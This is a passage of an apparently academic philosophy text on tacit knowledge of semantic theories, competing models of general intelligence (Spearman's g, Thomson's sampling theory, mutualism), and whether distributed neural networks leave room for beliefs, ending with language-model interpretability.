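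This theory has 20 axioms and also gives the right meaning for every sentence. Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether "a 5% difference" can matter, meaning the difference between 20 axioms and 21. The difference matters if the speaker's understanding can change in ways that one theory predicts and the other does not.

| | List theory | Word theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
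| New axioms needed for a new name | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Most sentences a speaker can lose with one state | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Axioms to revise if "a" comes to refer to Harry | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Axioms to revise if every sentence comes to be about yesterday | 100 | 1 | 10 |

The last row shows how revision can distinguish the word theory from the third theory. Suppose people begin to use "Fa" to mean that John was bald yesterday, and change all the other sentences in the same way. A speaker who fits the word theory has a single rule of combination, which she can revise after noticing the change in a few sentences. She will then understand all 100 correctly. A speaker who fits the third theory might notice the change in the sentences with "F", revise her axiom for "F", and still misunderstand the other 90.

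The verb phrase allows a similar test. The original grammar for the dog and the cat has one rule that puts a verb before its object, VP → V NP. The covering grammar has two separate rules for this order, one for whole sentences and one for phrases such as "the dog that chased the cat". Suppose a speaker moves to a region where people put the object first in both places. If she uses the original grammar, she can learn the new order from whole sentences alone and will then use it in the longer noun phrases too. If she uses the covering grammar, she has to change two rules and might change only one. A speaker could treat the two cases differently for some other reason, so a single observation would not be decisive. Still, two grammars that produce the same sentences can lead us to expect different behaviour.

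### Memory cells and nutrients

Davies also described a case in which the evidence from loss would be misleading. A speaker has stored the list theory in his head, with each of its 100 axioms in a separate memory cell. The cells form a square of ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two nutrients to survive, one supplied row by row and the other column by column, so a blocked supply can destroy a whole row or column.

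Suppose that the ten sentences with "a" occupy one row of cells. If the supply to that row fails, the speaker loses only those ten sentences, as he would if he had lost the word theory's axiom for "a". The ten sentences even depend on a common cause, the supply to their row. Yet this supply carries no information about John, since it keeps the cells alive in the same way whatever is stored in them.

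Davies therefore gave more weight to revision. If "a" comes to refer to Harry, this speaker has to rewrite ten cells, and adjusting the nutrients won't help. A speaker who fits the word theory only has to change one state to make all ten sentences about Harry. In Davies's view, tacit knowledge requires causes that are sensitive to the information the axioms express.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post about this debate, doubts that revision solves the problem, because someone might invent a mechanism that produces the right pattern of revisions as blindly as the nutrients produced the right pattern of losses. For instance, a chemical in the supply to a row might change "John" to "Harry" in every cell of the row. But if the chemical responds to evidence about whom "a" refers to, and determines whom all ten sentences are about, it seems to do what the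 state for "a" was supposed to do. The nutrients did not do this, so the chemical is less of a problem than they were.

The blog post also objects to calling this any form of "knowledge", because a speaker need not have the concepts that appear in the axioms and can't use them as reasons. That may be right, but a state can explain someone's understanding of a sentence without being knowledge in the ordinary sense.

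### Wright's objections

Wright accepted Evans's argument that tacit knowledge is not belief, but he had three objections to defining it by dispositions. One was that Evans's definitions leave no role for one of the word theory's axioms, the rule for combining names and predicates. On those definitions, anyone who has the right dispositions for the names and predicates already understands how they combine. Yet the word theory cannot derive the meaning of any sentence without that rule.

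Another objection is that Evans's definitions are circular. He explains tacit knowledge about the name "a" in terms of tacit knowledge about predicates, and tacit knowledge about predicates in terms of tacit knowledge about names. Wright admits that our ordinary idea of understanding a word may be circular in the same way. But he thinks a description of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do, and when, without presupposing other dispositions of the same kind.

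The mirror constraint avoids both objections. To apply it, we start with the speaker's understanding of whole sentences, which we can describe without mentioning tacit knowledge, and look for the causes those cases of understanding share. The rule of combination also has a role, because it corresponds to a cause common to all 100 cases. If a speaker has no such cause, the word theory is false of him and the third theory may be true.

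Wright's third objection is harder to answer. It is that the evidence about causes may not favour a theory with axioms about what words refer to. We could keep the list theory as our account of meaning and add purely physical statements, such as "one state of the brain is among the causes of understanding every sentence that contains 'a'". Together, these would account for the patterns of learning and loss without mentioning that "a" refers to John.

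Alexander Miller replied that a theory is still a theory of meaning if we require it to give the meanings of sentences, whatever its axioms are about. This supports calling the word theory a theory of meaning, but Wright could defend his list in the same way. Revision provides a stronger reply. Suppose the state that all ten sentences share can change, and that after one such change the speaker takes all ten to be about Harry. To predict this, the physical statements would have to match one condition of the state to John and another to Harry. They would then contain the information in the axiom for "a", only in different words.

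Wright also objected that, if Evans was right, philosophers should have studied how children learn language and how patients lose it before deciding which parts of a sentence need their own axioms. Instead they had mostly relied on the categories that the logician Gottlob Frege introduced in the nineteenth century and on their own sense of what sentences mean. This is a fair criticism of the philosophers, but not of the constraint. It also shows that Evans was far from answering the second question that Johnson and Lepore find in Quine. He had described possible evidence for one theory over another, but nobody had gathered enough of it to choose between two detailed theories of English.

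### Wright's pigeons

Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons, which can find their way home from places they have never visited. To explain this ability, one might first write a computer program that takes whatever a pigeon can sense and works out which way to fly. One would then explain how a physical device could run the program, and find out whether pigeons are devices of that kind. This explanation wouldn't require the pigeon to believe any part of the program. Wright thinks a theory of meaning is like the program, in that philosophers can devise it without doing experiments, and scientists can then find out whether people embody it.

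Wright added that the axioms need not correspond one-to-one to states of the nervous system. This makes his proposal looser than Evans's, but also makes it harder to say when it is true. Many different programs would get a pigeon home. One might compute a direction from the position of the sun, and another might look it up in a table. Wright acknowledged that philosophers urgently needed to clarify what it means for a system to embody information. Miller argued that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint and so cannot replace it. Miller has a good case, because without some such requirement Wright cannot say which of the successful programs the pigeon embodies.

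### Organisation and location

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Christopher Peacocke (1986) proposed a level 1.5, between Marr's top and middle levels, for the information that a system's procedure draws on. This level gives another way to describe the difference between the theories. At the top level, a speaker who fits the list theory and one who fits the word theory are the same, because both assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences. They differ at level 1.5, because only the second draws on the information that "a" refers to John. Two speakers who fit the word theory can still differ at the middle level, since one may process the name in "Fa" first and the other the predicate.

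The mirror constraint belongs at level 1.5. It is much weaker than the claim that the brain contains written rules or follows the steps of a derivation, and it doesn't specify where anything is located. Suppose the connections among a few thousand neurons store the meanings of all 20 words, and every connection helps to store several of them. Then no part of the brain is used only for "a". But suppose one combined change to many of these connections would make the speaker take "a" to refer to Harry and leave the other words alone. Only ten of the 100 sentences would then change their meaning for him. The speaker meets the constraint for "a" without having a separate part for it, just as the single-register calculator has no separate part for the carry.

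Such a speaker might not show the pattern of loss that Evans described. Damage to a few connections could make him slightly worse at all 100 sentences, because each connection is used for several words. So the word theory may still be true of him even if an injury doesn't remove sentences in groups of ten. A precise change to one state would be better evidence than an injury, but is far harder to produce in a human brain.

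The constraint requires a way to tell one state from another, and Wright noticed that Evans had not provided one. If any common cause were enough, the speaker's blood supply would count as the rule of combination, because it is a cause of his understanding of all 100 sentences. His whole brain would count as the state for every word. The state for "a" must therefore be able to change while the states for the other words stay the same, and changing it must alter what the ten sentences containing "a" mean to the speaker. This condition is not restricted to brains. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can meet a later version of Davies's conditions, although Davies denied that neural networks could.

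## General intelligence as a latent variable

Evans inferred common causes from the sentences that a speaker learns and loses together. The English psychologist Charles Spearman made a similar inference from test scores in 1904. He found that people who do better than average at one mental task tend to do better at others, even when the tasks are as different as learning French and telling musical notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is one of the best replicated results in their field. To explain it, Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, contributes to every task, along with something specific to each.

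General intelligence, or g, is a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that researchers infer from a pattern in measured ones. For g, the pattern is the correlations between test scores. A correlation is 1 if two scores rise together perfectly and 0 if there is no such tendency. At least two other theories can produce exactly the same correlations without g.

### The one-factor model

In Spearman's model, a person's score on each test is

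score = loading × g + remainder

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading is the test's sensitivity to g. The remainder covers everything specific to the test, including luck, and is independent of g and of the remainders on other tests.

Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for a reasoning test, 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for memory. Since the remainders are independent, two scores correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

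- reasoning and vocabulary: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- reasoning and memory: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- vocabulary and memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Among people with the same g, the scores would not correlate at all.

With only three tests the model is hard to refute, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. For example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, the square of the reasoning loading. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate 0.40 with reasoning, 0.35 with vocabulary and 0.30 with memory. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 must then be equal, and each is 0.168. Real scores need not fit this pattern, and Spearman thought the close fit of his own data was strong evidence for g.

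### Thomson's small abilities

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without g. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities. Each test uses a random selection of them, and a person's score is the total of their levels on the abilities it uses. Say reasoning uses 640 of the abilities, vocabulary 490 and memory 360.

On average, 49 per cent of the 640 abilities in the reasoning test will also be in the vocabulary test, which is 313.6 abilities. The correlation is this overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

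313.6 / √(640 × 490) = 313.6 / 560 = 0.56

In general, if two tests use shares p and q of N abilities, they have pqN in common, and the expected correlation is

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(p × q)

For reasoning and memory this gives √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48, and for vocabulary and memory √(0.49 × 0.36), or 0.42. Each share is the square of the test's loading in Spearman's model. A fourth test doesn't help choose between the models, because a test that used a quarter of the abilities would have the same correlations with the others as a test with a loading of 0.5 in Spearman's model.

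The match holds on average, because the exact overlap depends on the draw. The first correlation would typically differ from 0.56 by about 0.01 with 1,000 abilities and by about 0.04 with 100.

In Thomson's model, a person's total across all 1,000 abilities behaves like g. It correlates 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the three tests, and among people with the same total, the tests are uncorrelated on average. But the total is only an intervening variable. Someone who improves one small ability raises her total slightly, yet she does better only on the tests that use that ability.

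*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's ranking on g hardly depends on which set of tests they take, provided the set is varied. This agreement is evidence that the sets measure the same quantity, but the quantity could be an average rather than a single cause. A realist might argue for a single cause by comparing the agreement to that between Perrin's values for Avogadro's number. But Thomson's model also predicts it, because two large sets of tests each use most of the small abilities, so both give a good estimate of the total.

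Psychologists mostly ignored Thomson's theory. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a 2017 paper by Han van der Maas and colleagues, argues that the theory is hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to build a test that uses only one ability. Thomson's theory implies that such tests, if they existed, would not correlate with one another.

### Abilities that help each other grow

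In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, which they adapted from ecologists' equations for how species affect one another's numbers. In this model, the abilities start out independent, but each helps the others grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which gives her practice in reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

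The level x of each ability changes at the rate

a × x × (1 − x/K) + a × x × H/K

Here a sets the speed of growth, and K is the level the ability would reach alone. H, the help it gets from the other abilities, is the sum of their levels, each multiplied by the strength of that ability's influence. Growth stops when x equals K + H.

If vocabulary and reasoning influence each other with a strength of 0.3, a child whose K is 10 for both ends up at 14.3 on both. A second child, with a K of 12 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, ends up at 16.5 and 14.9, so she reasons better than the first child even though her K for reasoning is the same. If the two K's are independent across children and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. With three abilities and suitable strengths, the model can give correlations of exactly 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

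Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested the idea using three assessments of 227 children aged six to eight. Vocabulary and reasoning each appeared to help the other grow, as an earlier study had found. The psychologists simulated similar data and found that their analysis could have favoured a rival model, so the test was fair. But they did not change any child's vocabulary to see whether her reasoning changed, and an unmeasured influence, such as help at home, may have improved both. They also say that mutualism may create the positive manifold or only amplify it, which does not rule out g.

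### Three ways to read a latent variable

Like two equivalent grammars, these models fit the same data but assume different underlying structures. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that psychologists who use Spearman's kind of model cannot consistently dismiss this difference by calling g only a convenient summary. They consider three readings of a latent variable. A realist thinks it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist thinks it is a product of the human mind and need not exist apart from measurement. An operationalist thinks it is only a weighted total of the test scores.

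One argument against operationalism is that it implies different tests measure different variables. A test made of questions A and B would measure one thing, and a test of B and C another, so nobody could claim that all three questions measure the same thing. Yet some computerised tests give each person different questions and place everyone on a single scale. This makes sense only if a position on that scale is more than a total score on a particular set of questions.

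They argue against the constructivist that estimates can be wrong. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The theory allows that Jane may really be more intelligent, and it can give the probability of such a mistake. The test can rank them wrongly only if their intelligence has a true order.

A constructivist might answer that a model only has to fit the scores, not be true. Borsboom and colleagues reply with two models that fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If "true" just means "fits", assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. One could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. This is a good objection to someone who replaces truth with fit. It is less effective against van Fraassen, whom they mention as a constructivist, because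 he can say that the two models make different claims and still use either without believing it.

The direction of causation matters too. In the one-factor model, differences in g produce differences in scores. Causation usually runs the other way for socioeconomic status. Researchers calculate it from things such as income and education, so a pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it. Thomson's total is like socioeconomic status in this respect.

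The assumptions that users of the model have to make may be false, even if the model fits the data well. Borsboom and colleagues mention a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, treated as answers to test questions, fitted a standard latent-variable model perfectly.

Correlations also do not show whether people differ by degree or fall into distinct kinds. Suppose there are only two kinds of people, in equal numbers. One kind averages 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on our three tests, and the other averages the same amounts below it. If nothing else links the scores, the correlations are again 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, though the full distribution of scores might reveal the two kinds.

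*The Concept of Validity* (2004) says that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. By this standard, if Thomson was right, an intelligence test is not a valid measure of Spearman's g, even if it predicts school marks well.

### Explaining differences between people

Borsboom and colleagues argue that g need not be at work inside each person, even if it is a real cause of differences between people. In their example, Albert Einstein takes an intelligence test and has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no step at which g does anything.

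According to Borsboom and colleagues, the one-factor model supports the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower, but not the intuitive claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. For height, both kinds of claim hold, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach a high shelf just as a taller man could. Nobody has shown that the same is true of intelligence.

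A pattern found by comparing people may not hold when one person changes. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes.

Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which one person's scores varied over time along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. When they compared everyone at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted very well, although it was wrong about how most individuals varied over time. To find out how a person's abilities vary together, researchers have to test that person many times. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that the same dimension might describe both changes in a person's mood and differences in mood between people. A very stable trait would hardly vary within a person, so it could explain differences between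 people without explaining changes in any one of them.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answered that a g score only locates a person relative to others. If John's g is 1, 84 per cent of people are below him. If the population average rose by one standard deviation, John's g would fall to 0 although nothing in him had changed. In Borsboom's view, a scan of John's brain or genome therefore could not establish his score.

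This is right about the score, but it doesn't settle what produces the score. Being taller than 84 per cent of people is also a relative position, and John has it because of his height, which he would keep if everyone else disappeared. Something in John may likewise put him where he is on g. Borsboom doesn't rule this out. He finds a reading purely in terms of differences neither desirable nor plausible, and says that looking for genes for intelligence would hardly make sense if that reading were correct.

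### What brains and genomes show

Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) looked for those causes in the shape of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, they calculated g from several tests for 38,379 adults and compared it with the shape of the cortex at almost 300,000 points. People with higher g had a larger cortex on average, but the association was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in g. At single points the associations ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the larger ones were spread over many regions.

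Buchanan and colleagues used scans of 38,824 people to trace white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. On one measure, the number of fibre paths traced, 72 of the 85 regions were significantly associated with g. The two studies drew most of their participants from the same three groups of volunteers, so they are not independent.

Neither study found a separate part of the brain for g. That counts against the idea of a single organ of intelligence, but g could be a property of the whole brain, such as how efficiently its regions communicate, which is roughly how Buchanan and colleagues interpret their results. Thomson could have said instead that many small abilities depend on many different parts of the brain. Both studies compare people with one another, and neither changes a brain connection to see which abilities improve.

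The newest and largest genetic study, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 5 October 2026), combined data on 490,700 people. It found 620 places in the genome where common one-letter differences are associated with differences in scores, so there is no single gene for intelligence, or even a few. Common differences of this kind are estimated to account for about 16 per cent of the variation in scores. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* had reported far fewer places in 2018.

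Most of the new data come from one short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, with 13 or 14 questions. The researchers estimated scores for about 172,000 participants who had never taken it, using other information about them. Such a study can find genes that matter for reasoning, but it can't show whether different tests have a common cause.

Researchers can test whether a gene acts only through g by comparing its effects on several tests. If it does, those effects must be proportional to the tests' loadings on g. If reasoning, vocabulary and memory had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a gene that raised g by 0.05 would raise their scores by 0.04, 0.035 and 0.03. Grotzinger, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022), in *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, ran a check like this on seven tests, using estimates of how active each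 gene is in the brain. They found 76 genes associated with g whose effects fitted the pattern, and 62 genes whose effects did not. Several of the 62 sit close together on chromosome 17 and are linked much more strongly to reaction time than to the other tests.

The 62 genes count against the view that all genetic influence on the tests goes through g, though Spearman always allowed for specific influences. The 76 genes fit his model but do not establish it, because a gene that slightly affected all nerve cells might improve most of Thomson's small abilities at once, and its effects would then follow nearly the same proportions.

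*Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) tested the one-factor model on the genetic correlations between 12 tests. The fit was poor, at 0.71 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. So a single factor is too simple for these data, but g could still be a further factor that explains why the three correlate. Testing this would require more than three factors, for the same reason that three tests were not enough to test Spearman's model.

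### Telling the models apart

The three models differ most clearly in what should happen when an ability improves. In the one-factor model, improving a skill specific to the vocabulary test does not change the other scores, but raising g would raise each test's score in proportion to that test's loading on g. In Thomson's model, improving a small ability immediately raises scores on all the tests that use it. In the mutualism model, improving vocabulary helps other abilities grow, so the other scores should rise gradually.

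| | One-factor model | Thomson's model | Mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of improving one narrow ability | No effect on other tests | Immediate effect on the tests that use it | Gradual effect on other abilities |
| Two tests that use no ability in common, apart from any g | Still correlate | Do not correlate | Correlate if the abilities help each other |
| Correlations during childhood | Present as soon as g is | Present as soon as tests share abilities | Weak at first, then stronger |

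The last row is the least decisive. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* describes gradual emergence as a central claim of mutualism, but it could also occur if g became more important with age, or if older children used more of the same small abilities on different tests.

An experiment on teaching would be more informative. A school could give extra vocabulary lessons to randomly chosen children, then test everyone's reasoning for several years using questions that avoid the taught words. If the taught children moved ahead in reasoning at once and their lead then stopped growing, that would favour Thomson's theory. If they were level with the others at first and slowly pulled ahead, that would favour mutualism. If the lessons clearly enlarged their vocabulary but never improved their reasoning, g would remain a good explanation of why the two scores correlate. Even then, researchers would have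 to follow individual children to learn whether g describes anything that changes within a child.

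## Beliefs in a network without separate parts for them

General intelligence may only describe differences between people, but a belief is supposed to have effects inside one person on a particular occasion. For example, Henry opens the refrigerator because he believes his car keys are in it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. Philosophers use "folk psychology" to mean the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want, and "eliminativism" about beliefs to mean the view that beliefs don't exist.

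### Sixteen propositions about animals

Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have gills", and six were false, such as "cats have gills" and "fish have legs". The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input for each proposition is 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs", for example, is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

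Network A has 68 weights and five biases, which are fixed amounts added to a unit's total. All 16 propositions pass through the same four hidden units, and any one weight affects the answers for many of the propositions. The network also classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training set.

Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". If each fact were stored in its own part of the network, B should look like A with one item added. Instead, the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be recognised as the fact about eggs. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights can end up very different even if they learn the same facts.

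### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among its posits.
2. It takes beliefs to be separate states. A person can gain or lose one and keep the rest, and one belief can cause an action or an inference while another stays idle.
3. In networks like A and B, no separate state or part stores any one proposition. So it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition caused an answer.
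4. If the best psychological theory of human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in people fits folk psychology's description of beliefs.
5. When a better theory contains nothing like an old theory's posits, those posits do not exist. Caloric is an example.
6. So if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate step 2 with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer the butler is lying, and according to common sense, there is usually a fact about which one actually led him to it.

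Step 4 concerns networks offered as psychological theories. A network could instead be the machinery that runs a program containing separate beliefs, just as wires and transistors carry out a cash register's addition. In that case there would be no conflict.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and his colleagues did not claim that human memory works this way. Some critics doubted that such a network could learn even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since removed that doubt, but they are much more complicated than Network A, and whether step 3 is true of them is an open question.

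### Hidden separateness

Some critics of step 3 proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. In Network A, the four values for this pattern are 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and his colleagues answered that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has an activation pattern only while it is processing the input. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separate, since the same weights produce all of them.

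Another argument for step 3 is that networks which store "dogs have fur" seem to have nothing in common that a network researcher could describe. Andy Clark answered that researchers should look for similarities in how networks group their activations. His example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers compared the activations of its hidden units for different letters and sounds, and found that they fell into groups, with vowels separate from consonants. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but much the same groups.

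This is a good reply to the claim that such networks share nothing. But a group of similar activations for vowels does not amount to a separate cause for each belief. In an answer to Clark, Stich called their disagreements "relatively fussy and technical" compared with some larger issues.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argued against a different assumption, that if two memories share all their units and connections, one cannot be active without the other. They offered a network as a counterexample and asked what would change if someone disturbed it slightly.

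A much simpler network, with two inputs, one output and no hidden units, shows how this can work. A question about the hotel sets the inputs to 1 and 1, and a question about the train sets them to 1 and −1. A positive output means "not running". With weights of 3 and 1, the output is 3 + 1 = 4 for the hotel and 3 − 1 = 2 for the train, so both connections contribute to both answers.

Yet either memory can be erased without the other. Subtracting 2 from each weight lowers the answer about the hotel from 4 to 0 and leaves the answer about the train at 2. Subtracting 1 from the first weight and adding 1 to the second lowers the answer about the train to 0 and leaves the answer about the hotel at 4. Erasing the memory of the train therefore makes no difference when the network answers the question about the hotel, so in a clear sense that memory is idle at that time.

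Each of these memories has its own combination of weights, which is the kind of separateness step 2 requires. Someone could object that the memories are therefore not really distributed, but the calculator with one register had no component just for the carry, and we could still change its carry alone. Ramsey and his colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks like theirs turned out to have a hidden separate code of this kind, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that this was likely. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and had only 16 answers to learn, so it probably also allows changes to one memory alone.

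### How wrong can a theory of belief be?

Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 5 may not be. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he studied do not exist. Ramsey and his colleagues admit that no general rule distinguishes such cases from caloric, and that the decision is a matter of judgement. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief and still say that the word "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. Ramsey and his colleagues replied that by this standard phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things release, would also exist and would be oxygen.

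Egan (1995) made a related objection in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Quantum physics does not include tables and chairs or support our ordinary beliefs about them, but this does not show that there are none. Stich later gave up the argument. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he concluded that one cannot get from "folk psychology is badly wrong" to "there are no beliefs" without a theory of what makes a word refer to something, and he did not think such a theory would settle the matter. Caution seems right here. If people turned out to have lasting states that guide what they say and do, but could not lose those states one at a time, it would be odd to conclude that Henry never believed anything about his keys.

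### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett rejects step 2. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he describes a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program's code contained no statement that the queen should come out early. The tendency resulted from many other rules working together.

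Dennett thinks that human beliefs can be like this. When we say that someone believes something, we describe a pattern in what she does, and that pattern need not match any separate item in her head. The philosopher Radu Bogdan also denies that common sense assumes any particular architecture of the mind. On this view, discovering that the brain resembles Network A would not refute folk psychology, just as reading the chess program's code would not refute the remark about its queen.

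Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, work out what it ought to do given those, and predict that it will do it. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that she will duck, but nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles.

### When a pattern is real

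People also see patterns in clouds and horoscopes, so Dennett needs a way to tell which patterns are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) begins with six pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed every row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It then changed some of the dots at random, and the proportion changed, or noise, ranged from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

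You can always send someone an exact copy of a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Dennett calls this list the bit map. You can also describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the bit map, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

To apply this roughly to the pictures, suppose that describing the bars and stating the number of exceptions takes 40 bits. The most efficient way to say where the exceptions are is to number all possible sets of positions and send the number of the right one.

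| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to locate them | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 70 | 110 |
| 10% | 90 | 418 | 458 |
| 25% | 225 | 725 | 765 |
| 33% | 297 | 818 | 858 |
| 50% | 450 | 895 | 935 |

With 25 per cent noise, mentioning the bars still saves 135 bits, so the bars are real even though a quarter of the dots are wrong. With 50 per cent noise, a description that mentions the bars is longer than the bit map, so the bars are no longer in the picture, although the same program produced it.

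Jerry Fodor, one of Dennett's main opponents, thought that folk psychology works because the brain contains sentence-like beliefs, and that what we see in behaviour is an orderly process with some noise added. Dennett's pictures of bars were made that way, but he also made bars by a quite different process. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions, which gave blurred bands. Then he repeatedly picked a strip of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The bands slowly became bars with fairly sharp edges, though no step specified "ten black, ten white". In his view, the neat edges of our beliefs may likewise come from putting something much messier into words.

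### Two patterns in one person

Since the criterion allows exceptions, two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to Ella. They usually make the same predictions, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does kill herself, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. If both are right equally often over the years, and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett thinks nothing further could make one set of beliefs Ella's real one.

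This is hard to accept about something as serious as suicide. Dennett agrees that in the last moments before the act, what happens in Ella's brain would favour Brown. But he says that anyone who uses these details has stopped describing her beliefs and started describing the machinery. A realist like Fodor will answer that we should have been looking at the machinery all along. The choice between Dennett and Fodor depends partly on whether anything in the brain matches one of the two descriptions better than the other, and we cannot learn that from Dennett's pictures.

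### Is Dennett an instrumentalist?

Many philosophers have accused Dennett of treating beliefs as useful fictions. He encouraged this reading by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and not physical parts of anything. He was amused that one critic objected because centres of gravity are obviously fictions, while another objected because they are obviously real.

Dennett answers the charge by saying that the pattern is in the world. Some descriptions of a person's behaviour compress it and others don't, and we can't choose which. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. Dennett calls his view a mild realism, though he ends by saying that the view is clearer than either label. He also holds that beliefs, on his account, have effects, because he thinks that finding a pattern that predicts events is already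 finding a cause. For example, a sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what it means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does.

Dennett's criterion does not test whether a pattern is a separate cause, as the lookup table for addition shows. The table lists 10,000 answers, which at eight bits each take 80,000 bits. The schoolbook method, including the carry, describes them all in far fewer bits, so by Dennett's criterion the carry is a real pattern in the answers. But we cannot change the carry in the table while keeping the question the same, so it is not a separate cause of the answer. We can, however, change what the sign means without changing anything else about it. A belief in Dennett's sense can therefore be real without being a separate cause of any particular action. It may be little more than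 an intervening variable, and we cannot use it to determine which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion.

Others doubt the criterion itself. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's reason for treating simple, high-level models as compressed descriptions of detailed data.

### Changing one fact in a language model

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes lasting beliefs from active judgements. The distinction applies well to language models, where researchers have looked for both. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so a lasting belief would have to be in them. An active judgement would be in the activations.

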